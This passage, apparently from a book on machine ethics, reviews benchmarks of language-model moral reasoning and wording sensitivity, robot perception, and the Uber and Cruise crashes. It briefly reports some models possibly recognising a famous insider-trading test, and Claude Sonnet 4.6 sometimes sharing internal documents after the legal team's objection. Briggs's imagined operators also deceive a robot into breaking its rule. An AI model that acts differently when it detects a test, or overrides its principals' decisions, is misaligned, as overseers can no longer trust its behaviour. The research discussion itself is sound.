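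These results come from the models' thinking traces, the intermediate text they produce before answering. For several commercial models, only a summary of this text was available, which may explain some low scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst score for weighing considerations. But when Zhu and Lazar rescored the final answers of 13 models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

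Zhu and Lazar believe the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might mention, but the models had been asked only for an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria too. On a sample of 100 scenarios, the criteria from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own instructions, for instance because they required one line of argument. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Among the models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.0 to 90.2, GPT-5.4 from 70.2 to 89.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.6 to 88.9.

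The first result is good evidence that models can list the considerations in a written dilemma. The rise in scores is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both models were also tested on them. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 on the new criteria, almost the same as the largest models. Either small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones, or the new criteria are too easy to show the difference.

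Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody knows what a good human score would be. The closest comparison comes from Chiu and colleagues, who asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 scenarios. The two sets of analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, so good reasoning can score well below the maximum. RIET Lab tested whether 12 leading models could apply a moral principle to a case, and it attributes much of their low scores to the output format and the way it framed the task. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, suggests that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. That is plausible for written dilemmas, but the essay supports the claim mainly by inviting readers to try asking a model.

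### The facsimile problem

A model that has read thousands of discussions of the trolley problem can write another one without weighing the moral considerations involved. In the *Nature* roadmap, Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may produce text that looks like moral reasoning without responding to the considerations it mentions. The care robot that accepted every refusal of vitamins had a simpler form of the same defect, since it had made no mistakes even though its rule was wrong.

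The usual tests can't detect a facsimile, because they use material that a model could have copied. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine of the university where one of the *Nature* authors works, models have in effect memorised the whole internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. The *Nature* authors therefore want new questions that are unlike anything in the training text. Their example is about artificial insemination within a family, where the relationships are so complicated that a model can't rely on a standard discussion.

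They also want researchers to change one detail of a question at a time. Some changes should alter the verdict. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it is fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that responds to the right considerations will change its verdict in the first case and keep it in the second. Lecture notes from Stanford, *Moral evaluations*, compare this to two chess positions that differ by only one pawn but have different right moves.

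One contributor to the notes wonders whether people could prove their own moral competence by this standard. Perhaps they couldn't, but a person's right answers are still better evidence of competence than a model's, because the person has usually not read hundreds of published answers to the same dilemma and is less likely to be copying.

### Distribution shift

A skilled model can still fail on cases unlike the ones it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the cases the model handles in use. Suppose the care robot gives the wrong verdict on 2% of familiar refusals and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If one refusal in ten is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, but its makers will report 2% if they tested it only on familiar refusals.

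The robot gets 48 of 1,000 refusals wrong, and 30 of these mistakes are among the 100 unfamiliar refusals. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated in the cases where the staff have the least experience of it. On a ward where half the refusals are unfamiliar, the same robot's error rate would rise from 4.8% to 16%.

Testing the robot on a million familiar refusals would measure the 2% more precisely but wouldn't help estimate the 30%, which could just as well be 5% or 80%. The makers need cases from the new ward, or a robot that can recognise an unfamiliar case and pass it to a nurse.

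Unfamiliar cases are also hard to identify in advance, because a trained network may group cases differently from people. People would consider a refusal during a religious fast a new kind of case if the training data included none, but not a refusal that was only slightly reworded. If the network's verdict depends on wording that people ignore, rephrasing a familiar dilemma can make it unfamiliar.

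### The same dilemma in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how much wording matters when a language model acts as an agent. They wrote three simulated deployments, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions:

- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The stakes rise from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.
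- A technical-support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, who earlier declined one for lack of money. The price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.
- An agent for a financial company receives a question about what the company does with personal data. It has the answer, but its instructions are to send a link to the privacy policy. The data in question range from a name and email address to medical records.

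Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also made two versions of each combination in which extra information, such as the manager approving the use of the code, settles the matter, one in favour of acting and one against. They ran each of these 50 versions 20 times. This gave 3,500 trials per scenario, or 10,500 across the three scenarios for each of nine models.

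Four measures are based on how often a model chose to act. Each has a maximum of 1, and none requires anyone to decide which side of the dilemma is right.

Stability measures how consistent the rate is across the five wordings. Suppose the five rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 at every level of stakes. Their variance is 0.05, of which 0.0025 is the random variation expected from 100 trials. Libert and colleagues divide the remaining 0.0475 by 0.30, the largest variance that five rates can have, take the square root, and subtract the result from 1, which gives a stability of about 0.60.

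Monotonicity measures whether the rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It is the distance between the first and last rates divided by the total movement along the way, with a small correction for chance. A model whose rate never changes gets the full score. A model with rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 scores about 0.45, because its first and last rates are 0.5 apart and its total movement is 1.1.

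Decisiveness measures how far the rates are from 50%. It equals 1 minus four times the average of *p*(1 - *p*), where *p* is the rate at each level of stakes. A model that always acts or never acts scores 1, one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that acts half the time scores 0.

Pareto viability uses only the versions in which every party and every authority favours the same option. If a model chooses that option in a share *c* of the trials, its score is 2*c* - 1, so guessing gives a score of 0.

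The overall score for a scenario is the geometric mean of the four measures (the fourth root of their product), so a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. The last column below gives the largest difference, in percentage points, that rewording alone produced at a single level of stakes.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade | Average | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
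| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
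| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

In one scenario at one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. A model that did well in one scenario could do badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question. The models responded more sensibly to rising stakes, with only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs scoring below 0.9 on monotonicity.

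Libert and colleagues conclude that no one can yet meaningfully align agents built on language models with a set of values, because a system can't follow any set of values if its verdicts change with the wording. They suggest two possible explanations for the changing verdicts. A model may have a consistent policy that wording obscures, in which case training could improve its behaviour. Or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular texts, in which case only restrictions on how people deploy it would help.

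Three scripted scenarios can't support so broad a conclusion. One clear failure per model is enough to refute the claim that these models are consistent in general, but it doesn't establish how common such failures are. Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, where people might waver too, and the study has no human comparison. The 99-point shift is also the worst result from many comparisons, so it is little evidence of the effect of a typical rewording.

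Some of their data count against the conclusion. Four models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical leak, so their verdicts there hardly depended on wording. In an appendix, Libert and colleagues reworded a published scenario in which an agent is tempted to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in 0% to 88.7% of trials, depending on the wording, but Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B didn't break them once in 27,000 trials. Those three may have firm dispositions against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a famous test, which would be another case of the facsimile problem.

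A high score is also weaker evidence of competence than it may seem. Several models scored well on the leak by siding with the engineer regardless of the stakes. The care robot that always does what the patient says would get full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. Libert and colleagues present their measures as a minimum requirement, and warn that training a model to satisfy them could make it rigid.

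The data do support the narrower conclusion that a model's good record in one deployment is poor evidence of how it will perform in another, and that a test with a single wording is poor evidence even for the deployment it imitates. A hospital that wanted to use such a model for refusals of medicine would have to test it on those cases, in many wordings.

### Irrelevant stories

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant content to otherwise unchanged moral dilemmas. Some experiments suggest that pleasant smells make people more helpful and loud noise makes them less so, though critics dispute the evidence. Shaw and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images as distractors, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one unpleasant story, a drunk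 man at a railway station grabs your sleeve and breathes on you. The prompt then continues with "Later" and an unrelated dilemma.

In the main experiment, models chose between two actions in situations such as finding the victim of a hit-and-run. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that a model chose the action consistent with common moral rules when the right answer was clear.

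| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues report that distractors can shift a model's judgements by over 30%. That figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B alone, and about two-thirds of its drop also occurred with neutral stories, so any extra text seems to worsen this model's judgements. The evidence of an emotional effect is clearer for Qwen3 4B, because only the unpleasant stories worsened its judgements. The judgements of GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four models, moved by about one point. They shifted more on other people's everyday behaviour, where unpleasant stories reduced its verdicts of "It's good" from 35% to 29%. The images had much weaker effects than the stories.

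Three of the four models are very small, so the large effects may not apply to the models that companies deploy as agents. The results still help in interpreting other tests, because they suggest that a model can list most of the relevant considerations and yet be easily distracted from them. When Zhu and Lazar asked small models for criteria, Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the considerations on the philosophers' lists. The same model became far less likely to do the right thing in easy cases after a story about something else.

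Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests how the distraction works. After a story about a dirty roommate, the model generated text about how the user might be in a bad mood and what such a person would be likely to do. Language models are first trained to predict text, and stories may often show people in bad moods behaving badly. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Graff's argument from rule-following

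Joris Graff, whose distinction between weak and strong functional morality appeared earlier, gives a philosophical reason to expect bottom-up systems to go wrong in new cases. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked how a pupil can learn a rule from a few examples. The argument has three premises:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many different continuations.
2. People settle on roughly the same continuation because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the needs, reactions and practices that human beings have in common.
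3. Machines do not share this form of life.

Graff concludes that however well a machine learns moral examples, it may extend them to new cases in ways that people would find wrong or bizarre.

The first premise is a mathematical fact. The series 2, 4, 6 continues with 8 if the rule is 2*n*, but with 14 if the rule is 2*n* + (*n* - 1)(*n* - 2)(*n* - 3), which gives the same first three numbers. In Graff's moral example, a learner sees a host buy gluten-free bread for a guest who can't digest gluten, and hears that this was kind. The learner could conclude that it is kind to buy gluten-free bread for everyone, to buy guests unusual food, or to find out what each guest needs. The example itself doesn't rule out any of these. A child soon reaches the last conclusion because she knows what it is like to be hungry or left out at a meal.

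Adversarial images show that machines sometimes generalize from examples in strange ways. In the best-known case, which the notes from Stanford also cite, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but an image classifier changed its label from panda to gibbon. The classifier had agreed with people about ordinary photographs while relying on patterns that people don't use.

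The second premise needs only rough agreement among people, so it can hold even though the ethicists who tested GenEth often disagreed about refusals of treatment. The third premise is the most open to challenge. To continue examples as people do, a machine only needs tendencies that lead to the same continuations, and it could acquire these without sharing human life. Language models learn from an enormous record of human life, in which people say that they bought the bread and explain why. Users can also correct a model in words, for example by telling it that the other guests are happy with ordinary bread.

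Graff could reply that an explanation is only another example. Someone who hears that kindness means attending to people's needs still has to apply the word "needs" to new cases, and can do so in more than one way. But this is also true of explanations between people. For Wittgenstein, explanations come to an end, and people then just go on in the same way. Tests can help show whether a machine does too, though they can never cover every case.

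Test results so far are mixed. Delphi's verdicts on bears and meatballs went well beyond memorised examples. Correcting a model in words sometimes works. In the data question, GPT-5.4 always chose the favoured option once Libert and colleagues had added decisive information, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only about 72% of the time. It sometimes still chose to share details from internal documents with the customer after the legal team had said the documents contained errors. Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, but this didn't reliably help, and the distractors' effect on two models grew.

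We would expect these failures if Graff is right, but they don't show that the lack of a human form of life caused them. If it did, better training could never fully remove them, whereas failures caused by faulty training might disappear in later models. Graff allows that machines may manage in restricted domains. If the care robot's designers have already decided that only a refusal, its reasons and the likely harm matter, the robot has far less to work out from examples, and people can check a much larger share of the ways it might go wrong.

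## From sensor readings to morally relevant facts

MedEthEx and the language models received situations that people had already described. A robot has to work out the description from its sensors, which can be hard even when the moral rule is simple. Oliver Bendel designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, and *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) sets out its behaviour as a decision tree. The machine checks whether something is in its path, whether that thing is an animal and how big it is. A cat is in no danger because it is too large to fit through the nozzle. If the machine detects a ladybird, it stops and, if necessary, tells the owner.

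Recognising the ladybird is harder. Bendel proposes a colour sensor that looks for red or yellow, software that measures the size and spacing of the dots, and image recognition that identifies the whole animal. He combines all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots, and the machine should normally remove it. He concludes that such a machine is possible "without further ado" with the right sensors and software. But his article describes a design and a planned student project, with no test results. It shows that the decision tree is easy to write, but not that a vacuum cleaner can detect when it applies. For example, the dots aren't visible on a ladybird lying on its back, and a dead ladybird looks much like a live one keeping still.

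### Detection, classification, tracking and prediction

A driverless car typically turns sensor readings into usable facts in four stages. Its cameras record brightness and colour as grids of numbers. Its radar measures distances with radio waves, and its lidar does so with laser light.

- **Detection** picks out readings that seem to come from a single object. It can miss an object that is small, partly hidden or similar to its background.
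- **Classification** assigns the object to a category on a fixed list. Something that fits none of the categories ends up in the wrong one or in a category for unknown objects. Adversarial images show that a classifier can also go wrong on objects that people find obvious.
- **Tracking** links detections from different moments. If an object has moved 0.14 metres in a tenth of a second, it is travelling at 1.4 metres a second, which is walking pace. The calculation is only correct if both detections came from the same object.
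- **Prediction** extends the object's path into the future. It usually relies on a guess about where the object is trying to go.

Only the last stage gives the car a fact that a moral rule can use, such as "a person will be in my lane in two seconds". The care robot needs similar stages to interpret the signal from its microphone. Software has to separate the patient's voice from the television, turn the sound into words and work out what she means. If she mumbles "not now" and the software misses the first word, the robot will treat a refusal as a request.

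If each of four stages were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In practice the errors are often correlated, because a mistake in classification can also cause mistakes in tracking and prediction.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector can be very accurate even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose a car's detector raises an alarm for 99% of people and 1% of other objects, and one object in 1,000 is a person. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 people, and the detector raises an alarm for 99 of them. It also raises an alarm for 1% of the other 99,900 objects, which makes 999 false alarms. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99, or about 9%, are for people.

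The detector seems much worse than its specifications suggest because people are rare among the objects it examines. On a street where one object in ten was a person, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. This is another reason a good record in one place may not carry over to another, even if the detector works equally well in both.

Examining each object twice can help a great deal if the detector's errors are independent. An object that set off the alarm both times would then be a person about 91% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dotted slice of pizza that looks like a ladybird will still look like one a moment later. A moving car also gets closer to the object while it waits for the second look.

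### When to brake

The car does not need to be sure that an object is a person before it brakes. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person, *c* the harm of braking needlessly and *h* the harm of not braking for a person. If the car brakes, the expected harm is (1 - *p*)*c*, because braking is needless only if the object is not a person. If it doesn't brake, the expected harm is *ph*. Braking is better when

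*ph* > (1 - *p*)*c*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*).

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is in its path is above 1%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time therefore justifies braking, and it would still do so if failing to brake for a person were only a little more than ten times as bad.

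The car would still brake needlessly about ten times for every time it braked for a person, and needless braking can hurt people too. In August 2024 Cruise, a driverless car company, recalled 1,194 driving systems because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. According to the recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), this can increase the risk of a crash. The value of *c* therefore depends on the traffic, because a car that ignored traffic behind it would endanger cyclists by braking for pedestrians it had falsely detected.

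Setting the threshold also involves a moral judgement. If LADYBIRD's owner thinks that killing a ladybird is four times as bad as leaving a patch of floor dirty, the machine should stop only when the probability of a ladybird is above 20%. If the owner thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%. Two vacuum cleaners with identical sensors and estimates could therefore treat the same red speck differently. An engineer who sets the threshold without considering how bad each mistake would be still makes this judgement, and perhaps makes one that nobody would defend.

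### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The US agency that investigated the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published what the software had recorded. The table gives the main changes.

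| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
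| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away and kept detecting her until the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. When it classified her as an "unknown object", it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it soon predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. None of these predictions had her walking across the road.

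The software had a category for pedestrians, although people sometimes describe the problem as a missing category. It lacked the assumption that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Because it did not, neither her category nor her movement could correct the prediction.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this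 could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The concern about false alarms was reasonable, since *c* is not zero. Uber's rule against braking hard unless it could prevent the collision is much harder to defend. In the threshold formula, *h* should be the harm that braking would avert, which includes making a crash less severe. If the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39 mph, ignoring the time that brakes need to reach full force. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

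Uber expected software still in development to make some mistakes, and it relied on the operator to cover these gaps. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators contributed. The company had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The software's mistakes therefore only partly explain the crash.

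After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. According to Uber, that version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The developers knew about the crash when they made the new version, so the result shows little about how it would handle other surprises. It is good evidence, though, that the sensors had collected enough information and that the older software had failed to interpret it.

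The crash is weaker evidence that machines fail in open environments, because a person crossing away from a crosswalk was easy to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally seeing people do this.

### The collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses Exponent's report to reconstruct the collision, timing events to fractions of a second.

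The woman had walked through a crosswalk in front of the Cruise car and then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car's predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit her were consistent with a collision between her and the human-driven car, but its software did not account for that possibility. The human driver hit her about two seconds later. The Cruise car then lost track of her and afterwards classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when immediate braking would still have prevented the collision. The Cruise car sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

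One part of Cruise's design worked fairly well. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead and its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. Uber's software had treated unidentified objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Cruise's approach is closer to the threshold formula, because software that can't identify an object should still account for how bad it would be to hit a person.

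The software then made a worse mistake. After a collision, a Cruise car was designed either to stay where it was or to pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the software wrongly classified this collision as a lateral one, so the car tried to pull over. It had been still for about a twentieth of a second. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it did not need to pull over even if the collision had been lateral.

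A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because the resistance of her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Without the wheel slip, the car could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but terrible when someone is underneath the car. In this case, the car needed a different description of the situation, not a different rule for choosing between pulling over and staying still. Koopman argues that the recent history should have been enough to stop the car from moving without a human operator's approval, because a pedestrian had been nearby, a car had hit her, and the software had then lost track of her. An attentive driver who felt a bump at that moment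 would probably get out and look.

The car's tracking was accurate for most of the approach, but Koopman's timeline shows that it broke down in the last two seconds. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) sounds more favourable to the car. It reports that, according to Exponent, the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. An average over the whole event would also make the system look good, because the woman was easy to track until the other vehicle hit her.

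Koopman also criticises what the car did before anything went wrong. While the woman was walking across its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. The behaviour may not have been unusual for Cruise's cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated whether they were cautious enough around pedestrians, and had found two public reports of them encroaching on people in crosswalks.

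Drivers slow down at crosswalks partly because their predictions might be wrong, and the pedestrian may turn back. Software that relies on a confident prediction can misapply a rule about caution by slowing the car only when it predicts a collision.

Neither of these crashes involved a choice between two groups of victims. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022) found that the trolley problem dominates academic writing on the ethics of driverless cars, whereas companies' reports don't discuss such dilemmas directly. In Tempe and San Francisco, any ordinary moral theory would have given the right answer if the car had recognized that a person was in front of it or underneath it.

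### Better senses and the safety record

In some respects, machines perceive far more than people do. Uber's car had a lidar with a range of over 100 metres in every direction, radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and cameras covering its full surroundings. It detected the woman at night more than four seconds before the operator looked at the road. Sensors also don't get tired or distracted. But a machine may have better evidence than a person and still have a worse description of what is happening. Koopman similarly argues that good sensors and fast reactions make safety possible but don't guarantee it.

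Even good sensors have blind spots. When Cruise's car hit the woman, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, which contributed to the mistake about where the impact had occurred. A longer-range lidar would not have helped, because she was too close.

Crash records give some evidence about how often these weaknesses matter. Uber told the NTSB that its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit something in only two, and in one of those the operator had already taken over. This suggests that the cars were rarely the ones to run into things, but it doesn't show that they were safer than human drivers. The figures come from Uber and don't include the number of miles driven, and a human operator was ready to prevent crashes that the software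 would have caused.

After the San Francisco collision, Cruise used driving data and simulations to estimate that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This is a company's estimate of its own product, and it covers only one defect. Defects this rare are hard to find through road testing, because a company could test its cars for millions of miles without meeting the situation once. Cruise says that its updated software would have kept the car still after the San Francisco collision.

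A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers would need similar roads, weather and speeds, and the same definition of a crash. It would show whether driverless cars cause less harm overall, which matters most in deciding whether to allow them. It would not show that they understand a scene as well as people do, because a car could prevent hundreds of crashes by never being distracted and still fail to recognise a person underneath it.

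### Person, pain and consent

Facts about people are harder to infer from sensor readings when they depend less on what is visible. People have a typical shape and way of moving, and someone looking at a photograph can usually tell whether it shows a person. Developers can therefore collect many reliable labels and check a detector's output against them.

Pain has outward signs such as grimaces and groans, but they are not always reliable. The elderly woman may hide her pain because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, or grimace because the tablet tastes bitter. Developers also can't tell from a photograph whether she was in pain, so they have to label it by what she said or what an observer thought, which makes the labels less reliable. A detector that agrees with observers 99% of the time will repeat their mistakes about patients who show few signs of pain.

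A patient's consent depends on what she understands, whether anyone is pressuring her, what she has agreed to before and what exactly she is agreeing to now. Suppose two patients open their mouths and swallow a tablet. One knows that it is a blood thinner, and the other thinks it is a sweet. Video recordings of the two could be identical, so a better camera would not distinguish them. A robot would need to ask questions, remember earlier conversations and judge whether the answers are sincere. MedEthEx's autonomy score depends on facts like these, so that score would be the hardest for a robot to obtain by itself.

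Work on moral reasoning in robots often assumes that robots can derive morally relevant facts from sensor readings. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes a care robot that notices an expression of pain on a patient's face. The patient asks for medication, but the robot must consult a supervisor first and the connection is down. Scheutz uses the case to discuss what the robot should do, and explicitly sets aside how it could perceive that a situation is morally charged. That is reasonable, but it leaves out a step that can fail precisely when the stakes are high. In another of his examples, an instructor gets angry with a robot that has misunderstood a command, and the anger in his voice makes its speech recognition even worse.

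In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs imagines a situation where the ethics are as simple as possible, so that any mistake must come from somewhere else. A robot is in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans. Its one moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, so the robot refuses when the operator tells it to knock that tower down. But if the operator steers it in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight, it obeys and knocks the tower down, because nobody has told it what happens when it drives into a tower.

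Briggs then supposes that the designers fix this problem, and the operator starts to lie. He says that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. The robot believes him and knocks it down. The designers make the next robot trust its sensors over what people say. The operator now says that the owner has given him the red tower. The robot's sensors work, but they cannot detect who owns the tower, and the robot knocks it down again.

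The designers' last robot disregards everything an operator says after he has given it a forbidden order. This prevents the operator from fooling it, but also makes it useless to honest people. Someone who had merely forgotten which tower was whose couldn't explain his mistake to it. Briggs suggests that the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, knows that the order would break it, and still wants the robot to go ahead. It could ask, for example, whether he realises that going straight would destroy the red tower, but it would then have to judge whether his answer was true.

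These robots are imagined, so they don't show how often real ones would be fooled. But even to follow a single rule about soda cans, a robot may need to understand people's beliefs and intentions. The care robot may need the same understanding when a visitor says that the patient has already agreed to take her tablet.

Multimodal models, which process images or sound together with text, have probably narrowed part of this gap. They can describe a picture in ordinary words instead of choosing from a short list of categories, so they can produce a description such as "a woman pushing a bicycle across the road" even if no engineer listed it. They can also combine images with what people say, which a robot needs to do to learn about ownership or consent. Failures caused by short lists of categories are therefore less likely to last. False alarms remain a problem, because better descriptions don't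 make rare objects any more common. Delay is also a problem, because a car can't use a description that arrives two seconds late.

A multimodal model has only indirect evidence of consent, as people do. A nurse who watches a patient swallow a tablet has to infer consent from what the patient said yesterday, how the patient usually behaves and what people in that situation tend to misunderstand. A machine needs much of the same knowledge to do as well.

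## Background knowledge and the problem of relevance

Suppose the care robot's microphone and cameras work perfectly. It hears the elderly woman say that she doesn't want her tablet, and it identifies the medicine correctly. Her daughter has asked the robot to send a message whenever her mother misses a dose. Whether the robot should send one now depends on facts that no sensor in the room can detect.

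If the woman understands her situation and has asked the staff to keep her health private, sending the message would betray her. If she has been confused since last night, her daughter may be the first person who should know. The daughter may be good at calming her mother down, or she may respond to every missed dose by threatening to sell her mother's house. Perhaps the woman's husband hid his illness until it was too late to treat, and she and her daughter then agreed that neither would do the same.

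Someone who knew the family well would think of most of this without effort. The robot would need general knowledge, such as the fact that confusion can come on overnight, as well as facts about this woman and her daughter. It would also have to pick out the few facts that matter from everything it had stored. Philosophers call this last difficulty the frame problem, although the name first referred to a narrower puzzle in logic.

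### The frame problem in logic

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that one person could reach another by looking up a number in the phone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. One rule is that painting an object changes its colour, and another is that moving an object changes its position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can fill the gap with a frame axiom, which specifies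 that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

Most actions change few properties, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. If the care robot had 50 actions and tracked 200 properties, and each action changed three of them, it would need 150 axioms about what changes and 50 × 197 = 9,850 about what stays the same.

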